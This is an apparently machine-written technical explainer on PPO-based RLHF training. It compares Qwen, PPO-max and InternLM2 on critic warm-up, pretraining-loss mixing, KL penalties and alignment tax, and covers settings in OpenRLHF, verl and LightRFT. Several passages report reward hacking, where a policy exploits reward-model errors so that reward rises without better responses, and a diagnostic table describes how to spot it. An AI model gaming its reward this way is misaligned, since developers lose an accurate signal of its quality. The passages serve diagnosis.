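*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alibaba trained its first Qwen chat models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compares many variants of PPO, mostly on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, and combines the most stable choices into a recipe called PPO-max. The InternLM2 models, a Chinese family from 2024, were trained with both the supervised gradient and critic warm-up at 7 and 20 billion parameters.

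| Setting | Qwen | PPO-max | InternLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's starting weights | not stated | reward model | reward model without its output layer |
| Critic-only training | 50 steps | until the value loss was near zero | 50 iterations |
| Mixing coefficient | not stated | not stated | 0.5 |
| Pretraining data compared with PPO data | much more | not stated | about half as much |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.05 in tests | 0.01 |
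| λ for advantages | not stated | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Policy's learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Critic's learning rate relative to the policy's | 5 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |

PPO-max is the least certain example of the combination. The paper lists a language-modelling loss among PPO-max's components, but the chart of exam results shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models. So the other PPO-max experiments may have run without the loss.

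### What happened to other abilities

The exam in that chart is C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 Chinese multiple-choice questions on 52 subjects. Scores fell after PPO, but mixing in pretraining data made the drop smaller. The chart has no exact figures. PPO-max includes a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not prevent the decline.

The same kind of training changed how the models responded. For the English model, human judges preferred the PPO-max version on 62% of harmful prompts and the SFT version on 5%. On ordinary requests for help, they preferred PPO-max on 44% and SFT on 30%.

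InternLM2's published scores allow a more precise comparison of the models before and after PPO:

| Benchmark | 7B, SFT | 7B, after PPO | 20B, SFT | 20B, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 60.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| FLORES (translation) | 15.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 16.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 51.4 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.8 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
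| MathBench, Chinese version | 43.1 | 38.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.6 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 67.7 |

Across 22 benchmarks of exams, language, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the average change was −0.15 points for the smaller model and −0.01 for the larger one, which is almost no alignment tax. But there was no matching run without the pretraining loss or without the critic-only phase, so this result can't be attributed to either. The developers also repaired the reward model between rounds of training and released the checkpoints that did best on validation data.

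The pretraining loss did not undo the damage from SFT, at least on factual questions. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 63.7 on TriviaQA before SFT, 55.5 after it and 53.9 after PPO. InstructGPT weighted the pretraining loss much more heavily and reversed some declines of this kind. A coefficient of 0.5 may have been too small to do the same, or the chat model may have phrased correct answers in ways that were marked wrong.

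Bai and colleagues report, without giving values, that too large a coefficient considerably hindered alignment, while too small a one barely reduced the alignment tax. In their human evaluation on 300 Chinese instructions, the 14-billion-parameter RLHF model clearly beat its SFT version. The evaluation measured how much people liked the responses, but didn't test whether the model had lost any capabilities.

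### Does the critic's starting point matter?

In the PPO-max experiments, critics initialized from the SFT model and from the reward model ended up with similar results. Pretraining the critic made the early phase of PPO steadier. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* therefore recommends replacing learning-rate warm-up with critic pretraining.

The instruction to continue until the value loss approaches zero needs some care, because even a perfect critic's loss is rarely that low on fresh responses. A loss near zero on responses the critic has already trained on may only mean that it has memorised them.

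InternLM2's developers found a larger difference between starting points. The critic initialized from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations of PPO, but after about 20 iterations its loss was consistently lower and the policy earned more reward.

The amount of preference data might explain the disagreement. InternLM2's reward model was trained on up to 2.4 million comparisons, against about 30,000 for the Chinese reward model in the PPO-max experiments, so a critic initialized from it could inherit more. A simpler possible cause of the high initial loss is that the InternLM2 critic did not inherit the reward model's output layer and had to relearn the scale of the rewards.

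### Was the KL penalty enough?

Bai and colleagues found that the KL penalty was enough to prevent the alignment tax on benchmarks for skills such as common sense and reading comprehension, but not for code and mathematics. InstructGPT's developers could not fully recover reading comprehension performance even with a much stronger penalty.

The Qwen finding comes with the condition that it applies to "this specific reward model". If a reward model prefers responses close to what the SFT model already writes, the policy has little reason to move far, and a modest penalty can hold it. Several other differences could also matter:

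- InstructGPT's KL experiments used a 1.3-billion-parameter model, about a tenth of the size of the largest Qwen chat model.
- Qwen's pretraining data already contained instructions and answers, so chat training may have changed the model less.
- The penalty protects behaviour on the training prompts, and the two sets of prompts were different.

The coefficients themselves, 0.04 and 0.02, say little because Qwen's developers normalised their rewards. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

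Code and mathematics may need more protection because one wrong token can spoil the whole answer. If the chance of getting each token right falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, the chance of getting a 100-token program right falls from about 90% to 61%. The same change would lower accuracy on a multiple-choice question by only 0.4 percentage points, because the answer depends on a single token.

### How much pretraining text?

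Bai and colleagues call it imperative to use far more pretraining data than PPO data. InternLM2 used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data and kept its abilities. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because extra pretraining data mainly reduces noise, which also averages out over many updates.

Take the earlier example, in which the supervised gradient has a true value of 1 and single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. With a coefficient of 0.5 and 64 responses per update, the two data volumes compare as follows:

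| Pretraining examples per update | Push per update | Noise per update | Push over 100 updates | Noise over 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (half the responses) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 512 (eight times the responses) | 0.5 | 0.18 | 50 | 1.8 |

With 32 examples, a single update is mostly noise, but over 100 updates the push is far larger than the noise. This assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant and that the program averages over examples. If Qwen's program summed over them instead, more data would also have made the supervised gradient stronger, which would explain why the volume of data seemed so important.

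The content of the text is another possible reason. If code makes up 5% of the pretraining data, 32 random examples would contain one or two pieces of code, while 512 would contain about 26. InternLM2's developers kept long books and code repositories in the RLHF data to preserve the model's handling of long inputs. A small amount of carefully chosen text may be as effective as a larger random sample.

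### Noisy early updates can damage abilities

An untrained critic makes the first policy updates partly random, and random changes to the shared weights could damage abilities unrelated to the reward.

Only parts of this chain have direct evidence. *EVPO* showed that noise in the critic's predictions harms performance on the task being trained. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, PPO fluctuated early in training at every KL weight tested, so a stronger penalty did not remove the problem. Neither paper measured whether critic noise damages *other* abilities.

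The earlier toy example, where an old ability has a loss of $\tfrac12 b^2$, shows what to expect if it does. Suppose $a$ and $b$ start at 0, each of 50 early updates moves both numbers by 0.05 in a random direction, and a critic warm-up cuts the 0.05 to 0.02. The supervised gradient removes a tenth of $b$'s distance from 0 at every update.

| Technique | Typical distance of $a$ from 0 | Typical distance of $b$ from 0 | Average ability loss |
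|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.063 |
| Supervised gradient only | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| Critic warm-up only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The supervised gradient doesn't protect $a$, which stands for everything the supervised text doesn't cover. Warm-up reduces the movement of both numbers, so it partly protects abilities that nobody thought to include in that text.

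A biased critic would do more harm. If all 50 updates moved $b$ by 0.05 in the same direction, $b$ would end at 2.5. The supervised gradient would hold $b$ at about 0.5, but that would still cause a much larger loss than random noise does.

### Warm-up changes the effective mixing weight

A better critic makes advantages smaller. This shrinks the PPO gradient and so gives the supervised gradient more relative weight.

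The standard deviation of the advantages is 5.9 times that of the returns at an explained variance of −33.6, the figure from the *T1* run without warm-up, and 0.45 times at an explained variance of 0.8. If the noise in the PPO gradient shrinks in proportion, the supervised gradient becomes 13 times stronger relative to that noise, even with the same coefficient.

A cap on the total gradient norm adds to the effect. Suppose the cap is 1, and the supervised gradient has a norm of 1 and is perpendicular to the PPO gradient. If the PPO gradient has a norm of 13 without warm-up and 1 with it, the cap shrinks the supervised part to 0.08 without warm-up and to 0.71 with it. An untrained critic therefore weakens the supervised gradient when it would help the policy most.

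The coefficient is therefore best chosen after the warm-up. A value that worked without a warm-up may be too large after one and limit the increase in reward. Normalising the advantages removes most of this difference. InternLM2's developers did not normalise them, so their coefficient of 0.5 suits the scale of their own rewards and critic.

### The supervised gradient moves the policy away from its critic

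After the warm-up, the supervised gradient moves the policy for reasons unrelated to reward, and the critic's predictions become outdated:

1. The critic learns that responses from the starting policy earn an average of 0.6.
2. The supervised gradient begins to pull the policy towards ordinary text, and the average falls to 0.5.
3. The critic still predicts 0.6, so the average advantage is now −0.1.
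4. The critic trains on the new responses and gradually corrects the error.

The pull may be strongest at the start, because SFT has usually made the model worse at predicting pretraining text. One could therefore raise the coefficient gradually after the warm-up. One could also train the policy on some pretraining text before the warm-up, as InstructGPT's developers did during SFT, so that the critic learns the values of a policy that has already made most of this adjustment. The size of the problem is unknown, because none of the three recipes comes with a reported measurement of how far the supervised gradient moved the policy.

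For the same reason, the supervised gradient should be off during the warm-up itself. A developer who tries to freeze the policy by setting all advantages to zero removes only the PPO gradient, so the supervised loss would keep changing the policy while the critic is learning the policy's values.

### Shared weights

Sharing weights between the policy and the critic saves memory, but Hu and colleagues warn that it can reduce performance and that it rules out starting the critic from the reward model.

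It also undermines critic warm-up. With a critic loss weighted by $c$, the shared weights follow

$$g_{\text{PPO}} + \gamma\, g_{\text{supervised}} - c\,\nabla L^{V}.$$

Freezing the policy removes the first two terms, but the critic's term still changes the shared weights and therefore the policy's outputs. Training only the critic's output layer leaves the policy unchanged but limits the critic to the features the network already represents. After the warm-up, the supervised gradient changes the features the critic uses to make predictions. Separate networks avoid both problems, and all three recipes used them.

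### An experiment that would separate the effects

Testing how the two techniques interact requires four configurations: neither technique, each alone, and both together. All four should use the same starting policy, prompts and number of policy updates, and each should be run with several random seeds.

Suppose the average score on unrelated benchmarks is 60 with neither technique, 64 with warm-up, 66 with the supervised gradient and 67 with both. The separate gains add up to 10 points, but the combined gain is only 7, so the techniques' benefits partly overlap. A combined gain above 10 would mean that each makes the other more effective. The experiment should also include several mixing coefficients, because a single one wouldn't separate the benefit of warm-up from its effect on the balance between the gradients.

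### Finding the cause of a failure in the logs

Reward alone is a poor guide to response quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that under ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model. The change was visible in other measurements. Responses became longer, the KL divergence grew, and perplexity fell, meaning the policy had become very certain of its next tokens. A few responses also began to earn unusually high rewards, which an average can hide.

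The row on reward exploitation below follows those observations. The other rows are inferences from how the two techniques work.

| Problem | Reward | KL from the reference model | Supervised loss on held-out text | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | unstable from the first policy updates | jumps early | jumps early | explained variance at or below zero, sudden change in response length |
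| Coefficient too small | rises | rises | rises steadily | benchmarks fall slowly although the critic is accurate |
| Coefficient too large | barely rises | can still rise | falls | benchmarks hold steady |
| Policy exploits reward errors | rises | rises quickly | may not change | longer and more uniform responses that people do not prefer |
| Policy memorises a small supervised set | rises | no clear pattern | rises, while the loss on training examples nears zero | benchmarks fall |

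KL divergence is harder to interpret in a mixed run. The supervised gradient pulls the policy away from the SFT model, so KL should rise somewhat even when nothing is wrong. Response length is also ambiguous, because it grew when the policy exploited a reward model that favoured long answers but shrank in the runs that led to VC-PPO.

If two explanations fit the same curves, a developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the problem appeared and start two short runs, one with the mixing coefficient set to zero and one that retrains the critic before continuing. If only the second run recovers, the critic was the likely cause. If neither does, the reward model becomes the most likely cause.

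### Options in OpenRLHF, verl and LightRFT

Current training programs offer critic warm-up more often than a supervised gradient:

| Program | Critic warm-up | Supervised gradient in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | `--critic.freezing_steps` | option removed |
| verl | `trainer.critic_warmup`, 0 by default | no option listed |
| LightRFT | `freezing_actor_steps`, off by default | `ptx_coef`, 0 by default |

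OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes an option that freezes the policy for the first N updates while the critic warms up. In older scripts, this option is named `--freezing_actor_steps`.

Hu and colleagues list a supervised pretraining loss among the methods that OpenRLHF uses to stabilise PPO. But OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* says that the developers deleted `--ptx_coef` because PPO-ptx "was never wired up in the trainer". The loss may have existed in the code without ever receiving data. Anyone with results from an older version should check that the run logged a supervised loss before attributing any effect to it.

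verl's *Config Explanation* defines its warm-up as the number of iterations that train the critic before the policy starts to learn. Both of its KL options are off by default. A developer who changes only `critic_warmup` therefore gets a better critic but no explicit protection for other abilities, and has to write custom code to add a supervised loss.

OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer*, from an open-source training library, implements both techniques. During critic warm-up, it skips the policy update, including the supervised part. Afterwards, it computes the PPO gradient, adds the supervised gradient multiplied by `ptx_coef`, and takes one optimiser step. The warm-up setting counts batches of new responses, and the critic can be updated several times per batch, so 50 steps here may mean more critic training than 50 steps in other implementations.

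If a developer supplies pretraining text but leaves `ptx_coef` at zero, the program still computes and logs the supervised loss. This measures forgetting without changing the policy, but it takes extra computation. The trainer does not log explained variance, but a developer can calculate it from the critic's predictions and the returns, which the trainer stores. The result is a fair test of the critic only if λ is 1.
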